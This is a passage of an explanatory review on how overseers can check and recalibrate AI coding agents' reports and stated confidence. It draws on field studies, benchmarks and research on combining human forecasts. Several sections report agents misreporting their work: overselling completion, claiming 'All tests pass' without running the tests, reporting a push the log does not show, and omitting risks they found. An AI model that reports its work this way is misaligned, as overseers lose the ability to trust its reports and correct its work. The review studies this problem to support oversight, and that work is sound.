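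The same judge found a rate about 18 times higher in one group of sessions than in the other. Differences in tasks, models or users' habits could explain the gap, and any of them would make it risky to apply one team's correction to another. These data also can't be used to calculate a discount factor for each model because, as Transluce warns, each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

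### How much of the work a summary mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) also used SWE-chat, so its sample overlaps with Transluce's. The sample covers 5,851 sessions and 355,942 logged actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A language model split each agent's final message into claims, and simple rules or the model then matched the claims to actions in the log. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

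Much of this result follows from the method, which matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, and four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it summarized twenty.

A second measure has a similar ceiling. A model that saw only the final message tried to list the types of action in the log, and scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed actions. Even a reader who lists four actions, all correct, scores only 0.13 if the log contains 59.

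In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the agent's messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of its actions than in other sessions. For an overseer, a sparse report is therefore a very weak sign that the work will need correction.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They wrote the plan, the log and the report as sequences of actions, using six action types. They then took the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more closely than the log.

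Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally favor the agent's plan, and the median bias toward it was exactly zero. But reports tended to favor the plan more the further the agent departed from it, with a rank correlation of 0.55. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to fit the log better. An overseer who reads only the report may therefore miss a change of plan.

Misclassified actions could produce part of this pattern. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests, and does both, but the method labels the edit as running a command. The log then seems to depart from the plan, and an accurate report seems closer to the plan than to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that would not remove this error.

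### Why the reports are "thin" and not false

The same study also tried to measure false claims. Its language model judged that the log did not support 35.3% of claims. To test the model, the researchers coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Human and model agreed on 56% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the check failed. The model was also much too lenient. It accepted 66 of the 99 claims, and the human coder rejected 37 of those.

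Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. They call the information in the reports "thin" because they had a usable measure of what the reports left out, but not of how often the reports were wrong.

A claim that the log doesn't support can still be true. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, though the tests might have passed if it had run them. Other claims are harder to excuse, such as a report of pushing code to a remote server when the session log shows no push.

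Transluce used a much stronger model as its judge and refined the criteria against spot checks, so its labels are probably better. Still, the failed check is a good reason to compare any AI judge with human verdicts before learning a correction from its labels.

### What agents could have reported

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 37 software repair tasks to test whether short reports leave out only things that nobody needs. At four points in each task, a model used the full record of the work to write questions about matters such as failures, decisions and risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, but when it read only the agent's reports up to that point, it answered 52.0% correctly.

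The gap was nearly as large when the work succeeded. In the 30 tasks where the finished repair passed hidden tests, the final reports supported 57% of the answers and the full record supported 92%. Many of the questions concerned details an overseer could safely ignore, but the gap was still 36 points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervision.

One agent working on the web framework Django found a risk that it never conveyed in its progress reports. For some kinds of user account, changing the password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout.

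Human annotators judged that 55% to 59% of the missing information concerned events that the report mentioned but described in too little detail. In a follow-up experiment, adding bare mentions of events made no detectable difference to scores, but adding the supporting evidence raised them by 19 points over mentions alone.

A discount factor cannot correct for a risk that an agent's report omits, because the report contains no number for that risk to adjust. A reader who trusts every "done" a little less still will not know which job has the problem or what it is.

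Asking the agent is more promising, because the agents answered well in this test. But the questions came from a model that had already seen the record, and an overseer who hasn't seen it may not know what to ask.

### Why the field rate is 2% and the benchmark rate is 80%

In OverclaimBench, the file-review test described earlier, 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Much of the distance between that figure and Transluce's disappears when the rates are put side by side with what they count:

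| Source | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or silence about a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Same test | Same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Same test | False claim of a full review only | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

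Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of the benchmark runs, so 54.6% of all runs produced a misleading report. Excluding reports that simply didn't mention the unopened files leaves 35.9%. That is close to the rate Yang and colleagues found in real sessions, but the two figures measure different things and the match may be a coincidence.

The last two rows both describe real sessions. Most of the difference between them probably comes from the severity threshold, because Transluce's headline rate excludes cases like the menu link.

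The tasks and detection methods differ too. Smyth and colleagues used deliberately demanding reviews and had an exact list of the files each agent had opened. Transluce's judge had to find misrepresentations in ordinary sessions, and in many of these the agent presumably finished the work without trouble. A 1.8% rate of severe misrepresentation therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% of reports were accurate.

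### Applying a benchmark factor to routine work

Across all the OverclaimBench runs, a report that mentioned no gap was true about 37% of the time, by the formula given earlier. Suppose an overseer applied 0.37 as the discount factor to every claim that a job is done. In the first example, a check cost 1 unit and accepting a failure cost 4. With those costs, the overseer would check everything, which would cost 100 units per 100 reports. If only 5% of the claims in routine work were false, accepting them all would cost 20 units, so using the benchmark's factor there would cost five times as much.

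Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 25%. One field rate, 37%, is above that threshold, and the other, 1.8%, is below it. The 37% rate would favor checking if each of those reports concealed a failure worth 4 units, but a report can contain one unsupported claim and still describe good work. The 1.8% rate would favor accepting reports without checking, unless the harm from a severe case outweighs the effort of about 56 checks, as the loss of a production database easily could.

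An overseer can settle this only by measuring how often errors occur in their own work and how much harm they do. A random sample of 100 reports gives a fair estimate of common errors but is of little use for severe ones. If 1.8% of reports contain a severe error, there is a 16% chance that the sample includes none.

Field records may not include the outcomes needed to correct agents' reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could detect trouble only by whether a developer later changed the agent's code. Developers change code for many reasons, and they don't fix errors they haven't noticed. The sample is also selective, since the sessions come from developers who chose to record and share their work, and 83% of them used one tool, Claude Code.

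Work that is easy to check may also be unrepresentative. The independent evaluator METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If agents do worse on work that is hard to check, a discount factor learned from easily checked jobs would discount their reports on that work too little, the opposite of the error that a hard benchmark causes.

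## Experiments with corrections learned separately for each model

An overseer can learn a discount factor by checking outcomes as they arrive and updating the factor each time. MARGIN, the method of separate ratios mentioned earlier, works this way. Armstrong tested it on groups of models that answer the same question. A coordinating program chooses one of the answers, weighting each by the model's stated confidence. An earlier system of this kind used the same fixed table for every model.

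### A fixed table for every model

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had three chatbots of the time, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, discuss a question for up to three rounds. Each gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and a weighted vote settled the group's answer. Because the models nearly always reported high confidence, Chen and colleagues converted each report into a voting weight:

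| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

The researchers used the same weights for all the models and all seven benchmarks. The gain over simpler votes was small. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the group was right 79% of the time with these weights, 78% with raw confidence and 76% with a plain majority vote. On school mathematics, the figures were 85%, 84% and 83%. The main experiments used 100 questions per benchmark, so one percentage point is about one question. The researchers had also picked these weights after comparing them with four other sets on the same two benchmarks.

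The table spreads out reports that bunch near the top, but it corrects a 0.9 the same way whichever model reported it. Chen and colleagues decided against learning a map from data because it would have required many questions with known answers.

### How MARGIN learns a discount

MARGIN collects the known answers as the work goes on. It divides each model's reports into three confidence bands: below one-third, one-third to two-thirds, and two-thirds or above. In each band it keeps two running averages, the model's success rate s and its mean stated confidence m. After an answer with stated confidence p and outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), both averages move 4% of the way toward the new values:

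s ← 0.96s + 0.04y

m ← 0.96m + 0.04p

Each new answer reduces the weight of earlier ones by 4%, so the averages reflect roughly the last 25 answers in the band. Both averages start at the middle of the band, so their ratio s/m, the band's discount, starts at 1 and does not change the first reports.

A ratio based on few answers is unreliable, so MARGIN blends it with a ratio for the whole model. If the band has seen n answers, the discount is

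(n × band ratio + 100 × model ratio) ÷ (n + 100)

The model ratio is the sum of n × s over the three bands divided by the sum of n × m. MARGIN multiplies the stated confidence by the blended discount and caps the result at 1. Each model then votes for its own answer, weighted by its corrected confidence, and the answer with the largest total wins.

Suppose a model has given 100 answers in the top band, with a success rate of 0.60 and a mean confidence of 0.90, and 50 answers in the middle band, where the success rate and mean confidence are both 0.50. The top band's ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.667, and the model's ratio is (60 + 25) ÷ (90 + 25), or 0.739. With n at 100, the two ratios have equal weight, so the discount is their average, 0.703. If the model now reports 95%, the corrected report is 67%.

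The answer is wrong. The success rate falls to 0.576 and the mean confidence rises to 0.902, so the band ratio becomes 0.639, the model ratio 0.716 and the discount 0.677. This discount lowers the next report of 95% to 64%. If the answer had been right, the corrected figure would have been 68%.

### Why failures should not count faster than successes

It may seem prudent to move the averages further after a failure than after a success, so that an overconfident model quickly loses influence. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate. Let θ be the model's true success rate, and let s move by a fraction u after a success and d after a failure. On average, s settles where the upward and downward movements balance:

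θ × u × (1 − s) = (1 − θ) × d × s

Solving for s gives θu ÷ (θu + (1 − θ)d), which equals θ only if u and d are equal. If u is 0.02 and d is 0.08, the estimate for a model that succeeds 80% of the time settles at 50%.

The proof assumes a constant success rate and independent outcomes, but the damage also appeared in Armstrong's experiments. In one, using those two rates raised the calibration error from 2.9 to 27.4 percentage points. In another, with much harder tasks, the error rose by 3.7 points, an inconclusive result. An overseer who is especially worried about failures can keep the estimate unbiased and require a higher corrected probability before accepting work.

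### Results on coding tasks

Armstrong tested 18 open models, nine hosted in the cloud and nine running locally in compressed form. For every task, each model wrote a program in a single answer, rather than a long agent run, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. MARGIN started with no history and corrected all the reports on a task before receiving the programs' test results. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points here, so 72.72 corresponds to 0.73 on the scale used earlier.

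| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench (hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 | 257 | 144 |
| ECE, raw reports | 12.80 | 17.51 | 72.72 |
| ECE, MARGIN | 2.02 | 1.90 | 13.04 |
| Right answer had the higher confidence, raw | 46.5% | 49.9% | 42.4% |
| Right answer had the higher confidence, MARGIN | 81.7% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| Chosen program was correct, raw | 94.51% | 87.94% | 13.89% |
| Chosen program was correct, MARGIN | 95.33% | 92.26% | 27.87% |

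The middle rows show how often a model that got a task right was more confident than one that got the same task wrong, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%.

On BigCodeBench, more confident models tended to be less accurate. The correlation between a model's mean confidence and its pass rate was −0.692, and trusting the more confident of two models was worse than picking one at random. Discounting each model's confidence separately can reverse such an ordering, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

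Part of the improvement in choosing programs depends on how the experiment broke ties. The vote combined only identical programs, and many models stated the same round numbers, so with raw confidence the leading programs tied on 60% to 79% of the tasks. The experiment broke these ties using a fixed order of model names, and the HumanEval gain was only 0.8 points and inconclusive, apparently because a strong model came early in the list. When Armstrong instead averaged over the tied programs, the gains were 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench.

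All these gains are relative to a vote weighted by raw confidence. Armstrong doesn't show that the corrected vote beats always using the strongest model. MARGIN also received the test result for every program after each choice. An overseer who has those results before choosing can pick a program that passed. The correction is useful when outcomes arrive after the decision, or when the overseer checks some tasks and applies what they learn to other tasks.

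### Where simpler methods did better

Armstrong compared MARGIN with five other methods that learned from the same outcomes. Two kept tables of success rates for ten confidence bands. One adjusted a Platt curve slightly after each answer. Another used a single ratio computed over the model's last 200 answers. The fifth reported the model's success rate over those 200 answers without using the stated confidence.

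With no history on HumanEval and MBPP, MARGIN clearly beat one of the tables, and its comparisons with the other four methods were inconclusive. On BigCodeBench, four of the five methods had a lower ECE than MARGIN. The plain success rate, which gives all of a model's current answers the same number, had an ECE almost 9 points lower than MARGIN's. It can't distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones, but ECE doesn't measure that ability.

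MARGIN's slow start probably explains most of this. Its discount begins at 1 (no correction), and each model gave only about 136 usable answers on BigCodeBench. The starting value's weight averages about 18% over those answers. Leaving 18% of the original error uncorrected would produce an ECE of about 13, which is roughly what Armstrong measured. The success-rate method uses real outcomes from the first answer on.

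### When the work changes

In a second set of experiments, the nine cloud models finished one set of tasks and moved to another. Each method kept what it had learned and went on learning. The table shows ECE after the change for MARGIN and two of its five competitors.

| Change of work | Raw | MARGIN | Platt curve | Success rate, last 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
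| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 40.4 |
| Science questions to harder business questions | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| School mathematics to competition mathematics | 26.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| HumanEval, same programs with stricter tests | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| MBPP, same programs with stricter tests | 18.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

MARGIN had a lower error than all five other methods on both moves to BigCodeBench. On the business questions it beat four of them, and its small lead over the Platt curve was inconclusive. In mathematics, only its lead over the Platt curve was statistically clear, and barely so. With the stricter tests, none of the comparisons with the five methods was conclusive.

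The length of a method's memory seems to have mattered most. While the models worked on BigCodeBench, results from HumanEval filled about two-thirds of the 200-answer window on average, but carried only about 19% of the weight in MARGIN's averages. Armstrong tried smaller updates, which lengthened MARGIN's memory from about 25 answers to about 200. On the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, the longer memory raised MARGIN's ECE from 13 to 47, slightly worse than that of the methods with a 200-answer window.

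Relying more heavily on recent outcomes makes the estimate noisier. When each new outcome has a weight of 4%, the estimated success rate of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points, however long the model has been running. Doubling the weight to 8% improved the results on both moves to BigCodeBench but worsened them when only the tests became stricter.

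The bands and the blending contributed little. With one band instead of three, ECE was nearly the same on four of the six changes. Removing the blending made no clear difference on those four and improved the results with stricter tests. In these experiments, a single running ratio for each model would have done almost as well as the full method.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) offers a possible reason. Across 20 models and six benchmarks, differences in confidence came largely from judgments of difficulty that the models shared and a separate threshold for each model. A single ratio can correct much of the difference in thresholds, but it can't add the information the reports lack about which tasks suit one model better than another.

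### When the overseer checks only the chosen answer

Checking every model's answer on every task is expensive, so Armstrong also tested MARGIN with fewer checks. MARGIN first learned from full results on the old tasks. On each new task, it received the outcome only for the model with the highest corrected confidence.

MARGIN's ECE across all the models rose from 13.0 to 46.5 when the tasks changed from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, and from 11.9 to 41.8 when they changed from MBPP to BigCodeBench. It rose by about six points on the business questions and on mathematics, and showed no clear change with the stricter tests. The other five methods did worse than MARGIN on both changes to BigCodeBench.

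Models that MARGIN seldom chose kept discounts from the easier work, where their confidence had been close to accurate. Having fewer checks could account for most of the damage. If 144 checks were spread evenly over nine models, each model would get 16, too few to keep its discount from mostly reflecting the easier work. The same rough calculation as before gives an ECE of about 50 even if the overseer chose at random which answers to check. Checking some of the unchosen answers, as Armstrong suggests but did not test, would keep every model's discount up to date, but it might not restore accuracy quickly without more checks overall.

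A discount factor is therefore only as up to date as the checks used to estimate it. How much new checking it needs depends on how much the work has changed since then, and an overseer who stops checking may not notice the change.

The models never saw their corrected scores and kept no memory between tasks, so they could not have adapted their reports to the correction.

### Training agents to report calibrated confidence

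A developer can train the agents to report more accurately instead of correcting their reports afterward. This requires being able to retrain the model, whereas a recalibration map works on any model that states a confidence.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted an isotonic map to a model's stated confidence on factual questions and cut its expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, would have trouble achieving this, because the model is more likely to memorize facts than to adjust its confidence systematically.

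*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for stating accurate confidence. In the main setup, one agent searches for the answer to part of a question and sends a report to a second agent, which can rely on the report or search further. The report includes the first agent's probability of being right. During training, the reward for confidence is 1 − (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is based on the Brier score, and an agent does best under it by reporting the probability it believes. A second training signal pushes the probability directly toward the outcome. All the agents were versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

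On questions that require several searches, the trained pair was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a pair trained only on the task, without passing on any confidence, and 50.5% for a single trained agent. The trained pair's confidence in its final answers also separated right from wrong better, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.63 for the pair trained only on the task. Rescaling the task-only pair's reports could not have produced this gain.

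Fan and colleagues then hid the probabilities from the second agent, which lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%. Replacing them with random numbers lowered it to 49.3%. In mathematics, where the second agent reviewed a complete solution, hiding the probabilities lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 77.4%, but random numbers lowered it to 73.1%. An agent that can inspect the work itself can do nearly as well without a confidence report, but it can still be misled by random numbers.

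In another test, Fan and colleagues removed the direct training signal for calibration, and accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of agents that exchanged no confidence. They conclude that an uncalibrated confidence signal can be worse than none. This test supports that conclusion less strongly than the one with random numbers, because they removed the training signal only for the second agent, so the first agent's reports were presumably still calibrated.

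Agents trained to report their confidence can still need correction when the task changes. Fan and colleagues gave agents trained on two-step questions a set of four-step questions, which they answered correctly 20.2% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.174, far better than the 0.674 for agents trained only on the task, but always stating 20.2% confidence would have scored better still, at 0.161. The AUROC was still 0.76, so the reports were useful for ranking answers, and a recalibration map could have brought the stated confidence closer to the actual accuracy.

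That ranking could help an overseer decide what to recheck. In the main setup, accuracy rose by 0.74 points when the system redid the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence. Redoing a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, because a second attempt sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies similar training to an agent working alone. The training scores the confidence the agent states at each step against the final outcome, so that the agent can verify its work or ask a human for help before the task ends.

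### Correcting a whole panel

Correcting each model separately does not account for models that make the same mistakes. MARGIN adds up the corrected votes as if each were independent evidence, so several models that share a mistake can outvote one that is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were all wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

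Choosing models from different developers may help only a little. In *Nine Judges*, errors were nearly as correlated between model families as within them. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

One remedy is to correct the panel's answer as a whole, using information about how the agents came to agree. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied panels in which agents answered alone, debated, or passed answers along a chain or through other networks. The share of agents that chose the winning answer poorly predicted its accuracy. On school mathematics, agents working alone gave different wrong answers, so the winning answer was more reliable than its vote share suggested. On questions that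 invite common misconceptions, agents in a chain settled on the same wrong answer, so the vote share overstated the answer's reliability.

Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the chance that the panel's answer is right. It accounts for which agents saw each other's answers, which tended to fail together on similar questions, and which share a model family or prompt. It also compares the panel with the same agents answering alone.

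| Confidence in the panel's answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 18.0 | 0.73 |
| Share of votes, Platt scaling | 8.2 | 0.73 |
| Share of votes, best rescaling tested | 7.0 | 0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 5.6 | 0.84 |

Rescaling the vote share removed most of the calibration error, and the new information raised the AUROC. Most of that gain came from the record of how the agents were related. A version of the network without the comparison to agents working alone reached an AUROC of 0.81, and it avoids running every agent a second time. The full method still performed well on a communication pattern missing from its training data, with an ECE of 6.6 and an AUROC of 0.82. Like any learned correction, it needs training questions with known answers.

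In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) asked small models each mathematics question with five prompts, ranging from cautious to confident, and learned a separate correction for each prompt. Because all of the panel's answers may be wrong, their method reserves some probability for that case. For one model on a hard benchmark, the method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06, compared with 0.21 when agreement among five ordinary answers was used as the confidence level. On easier questions, agreement had a slightly lower ECE, 0.02 compared with 0.03.

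An overseer with no checked outcomes can still use disagreements between models to estimate how reliable each one is. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) start from a provisional guess at each correct answer, rate each model by how often it agrees with those guesses, use the ratings to improve the guesses, and repeat until the ratings settle. With nine small models and 1,560 questions, the resulting weights gave 76.9% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for equal weights. Weights learned from known answers gave 76.2%, but the gap between the two sets of learned weights is too small to be conclusive.

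A related method in *Nine Judges* did slightly worse than a majority vote on one benchmark and only slightly better on another. The nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so there was probably little to gain from weighting them. Rozza and colleagues combined models of very different quality, but even there the method recovered only their relative reliability. The method's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, about 22 points above their accuracy, so an overseer would still need some checked outcomes to correct that confidence.

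## Studies of recalibrating and combining human forecasts

Statisticians and psychologists were correcting people's probability estimates decades before anyone did the same for language models. Some of their studies cover thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions with known answers. They show how much correction can improve estimates when many outcomes are known, and they include many cases in which the right correction makes an estimate more confident.

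### A report as evidence

A discount factor lowers a report on the assumption that it is too high. The Bayesian approach is more general: the overseer treats the report as evidence and interprets it using a model of the person or program that produced it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to work by Winkler in 1968 and Morris in 1974, and lists Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1979) among those who developed it. Morris wrote that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information."

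Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using that information:

odds of success after the report = odds before the report × (how often successes get this report ÷ how often failures get it)

Model A from the first example succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks, so its odds of success before any report are 60 to 40, or 1.5. It reported 90% on 40 of its 60 successes (0.667) and on 10 of its 40 failures (0.25). A 90% report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.667 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.67, which raises them to 4, a probability of 80%. The band table gave the same answer. Model B reported 95% on every task, so its report multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged.

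The rule doesn't use the number 90% itself, so it would work equally well if the model had output "done" or "probably fine", provided the overseer had a record of when it did so.

It also suggests how to adjust when tasks get easier. Suppose model A moves to routine work where it succeeds 90% of the time, and its ratios stay the same. The odds before the report are now 9 to 1, so a report of 90% means about a 96% chance of success, and a report of 70% means 80% instead of 40%. The ratios may change with the work, but the overseer can at least update the success rate without relearning the ratios.

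### Recalibration in log-odds

Forecasting researchers usually correct probabilities with the same curve as Platt scaling. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, give it in this form:

corrected log-odds = shift + slope × stated log-odds

When the shift is zero, the slope alone determines whether the correction moves a report toward 50% or away from it. A report of exactly 50% doesn't change.

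| Stated probability | Slope 0.5 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 75% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% |

A slope below 1 corrects the forecasts of an overconfident person, for whom events given a 90% chance happen perhaps 75% of the time and events given a 10% chance happen 25% of the time. A slope above 1 corrects the forecasts of someone who is too cautious, and often a group's average forecast as well.

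Adjusting the slope alone cannot correct an agent that consistently overstates its success. In the coding tests described earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of working, and 35% of them worked. No positive slope can move 73% below 50%, but a shift of about −1.6 in log-odds would move it to 35%.

### Why an average may need sharpening

An average of several forecasts tends to be too cautious even when each forecast is well calibrated. Han and Budescu summarize two reasons given by Baron and colleagues (2014). First, errors near the ends of the scale mostly go toward the middle, since someone whose best estimate is 98% has far more room to err downward than upward. Second, forecasters move toward 50% when they feel they lack information, although the group as a whole may have it. Extremizing means moving the average away from the middle to correct for this.

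How far to push a combined forecast toward 0 or 1 depends on whether the forecasters have different information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each correctly puts the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5, which is what a slope of 2 would produce. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so an overseer can't tell from the reports alone which estimate is right.

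Ten copies of one agent that read the same files are closer to a group of forecasters who all have the same information. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need for extremizing and can even make the best estimate more cautious than the average. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise finds that extremizing is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the whole group.

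Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, the ordinary frequency of the event, rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast. Likewise, if agents complete 27% of some kind of task and several well-calibrated agents with separate evidence each report a 40% chance of success, the combined estimate should usually be higher than 40%, whereas a slope centered on 50% would lower it.

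Group averages have mostly needed extremizing, which means moving them closer to 0 or 1. Han and Budescu report that Mellers and colleagues (2014) fitted a slope to forecasts by more than 2,000 people in a geopolitical tournament, where a slope above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. The best value was generally above 1, though sometimes below. Baron and colleagues used the same data and found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other forecasters', and that medians needed less than means.

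### Correcting before or after averaging

Researchers tested whether to recalibrate forecasts before or after combining them, using data from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a website where volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a downgrade of Greek government debt. The data covered 1,401 people and 176 questions about whether something would happen by a given date. The researchers fitted each correction to 90% of the questions and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this until every question had been used for testing.

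| Method | Brier score | Improvement over a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each person separately, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8.0% |
| Correct each person separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Correcting the forecasts before averaging them worked best, but only when the averaging used log-odds. Averaging the corrected probabilities pulls the result back toward 0.5, which undoes part of the correction.

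In the third method, the fitted shared curve turned a stated 50% into about 33%, 70% into 57% and 90% into 86%. This correction was largely a downward shift, since the volunteers had overestimated the chance of change and most of the events never happened. The curve for the plain average instead lowered averages below about 68% and raised those above, which both removed an upward bias and sharpened the result. An overseer who discounts every report by the same factor would wrongly lower the high averages too.

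### How much history a personal correction needs

In the last two rows of the table, every volunteer has a separate curve. Some people needed their low forecasts raised and their high ones lowered, and others needed the reverse. The method pulled the curves of people with short records toward the group's, so someone with a single forecast got nearly the shared correction. Even so, the personal curves improved the average score only from 0.112 to 0.110, and the shared curve did better on 131 of the 176 questions.

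A correction fitted to one person's very short track record mostly captures luck. Han and Budescu illustrate their method with two professional forecasters who predicted euro-area inflation in the same survey in 2001. The slope that best fit this one outcome was 0.62 for one forecaster and 3.91 for the other. Nobody could have known either slope in advance, and one outcome is weak evidence of which slope would suit the next forecast.

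A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose reporters' overstatements vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of t. A shared correction then misses a typical reporter by about t. A personal correction learned from n checked outcomes misses by about √(v/n), where v is the variance of a single outcome and is at most 0.25. The personal correction is better once n exceeds v/t²:

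| Spread between reporters | Outcomes needed for each reporter |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | about 6 |
| 10 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 |

The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overstated their finished work by 38, 55 and 34 points, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. By this estimate, correcting each model separately would be worthwhile after about 20 checked outcomes per model. However, the standard deviation is estimated from only three models, and the checked outcomes would have to come from similar work.

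The overseer can blend the two. The best blend gives the personal correction a weight of n/(n + v/t²). MARGIN's blending rule has the same form, and its constant of 100 corresponds to a spread of five points.

These estimates assume that the future will resemble the past. In *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019) prove that recalibrating a forecaster with an archive of its past results can improve its expected score, and they test the method on an electronic circuit and on El Niño forecasts. The proof assumes that the forecasting system is roughly stable and that its current errors resemble its past ones.

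Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, correct forecasts as outcomes arrive, with guarantees that hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Their method needs a few hundred outcomes to keep the average score within 0.1 of the original forecaster's, while an earlier method needs more than ten thousand. A margin of 0.1 is large on the Brier scale, so such a guarantee is of little use to an overseer with a few dozen checks per model.

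### Bias, information and noise

Forecasts go wrong in three ways, and a discount fully corrects only one of them. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates all three with an example in which forecasters estimate the chance of getting two heads from two flips of a fair coin.

- A forecaster who knows nothing about the flips should say 25%. One who has seen the first flip says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation reflects **information**.
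- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. The error has a consistent direction, so it is **bias**.
- A forecaster who has seen an unrelated flip, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 50% or 0%. The answers vary as much as the informed forecaster's, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is **noise**.

Satopää and colleagues estimated all three for participants in the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some people to training in probability and some to teams. It also grouped the top 2% each year into teams of "superforecasters". Their main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled.

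Removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by roughly 50%, removing all bias would have cut it by roughly 25%, and perfect information would have eliminated the rest. The share due to bias ranged from 17% to 35% across comparisons. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was meant to reduce bias.

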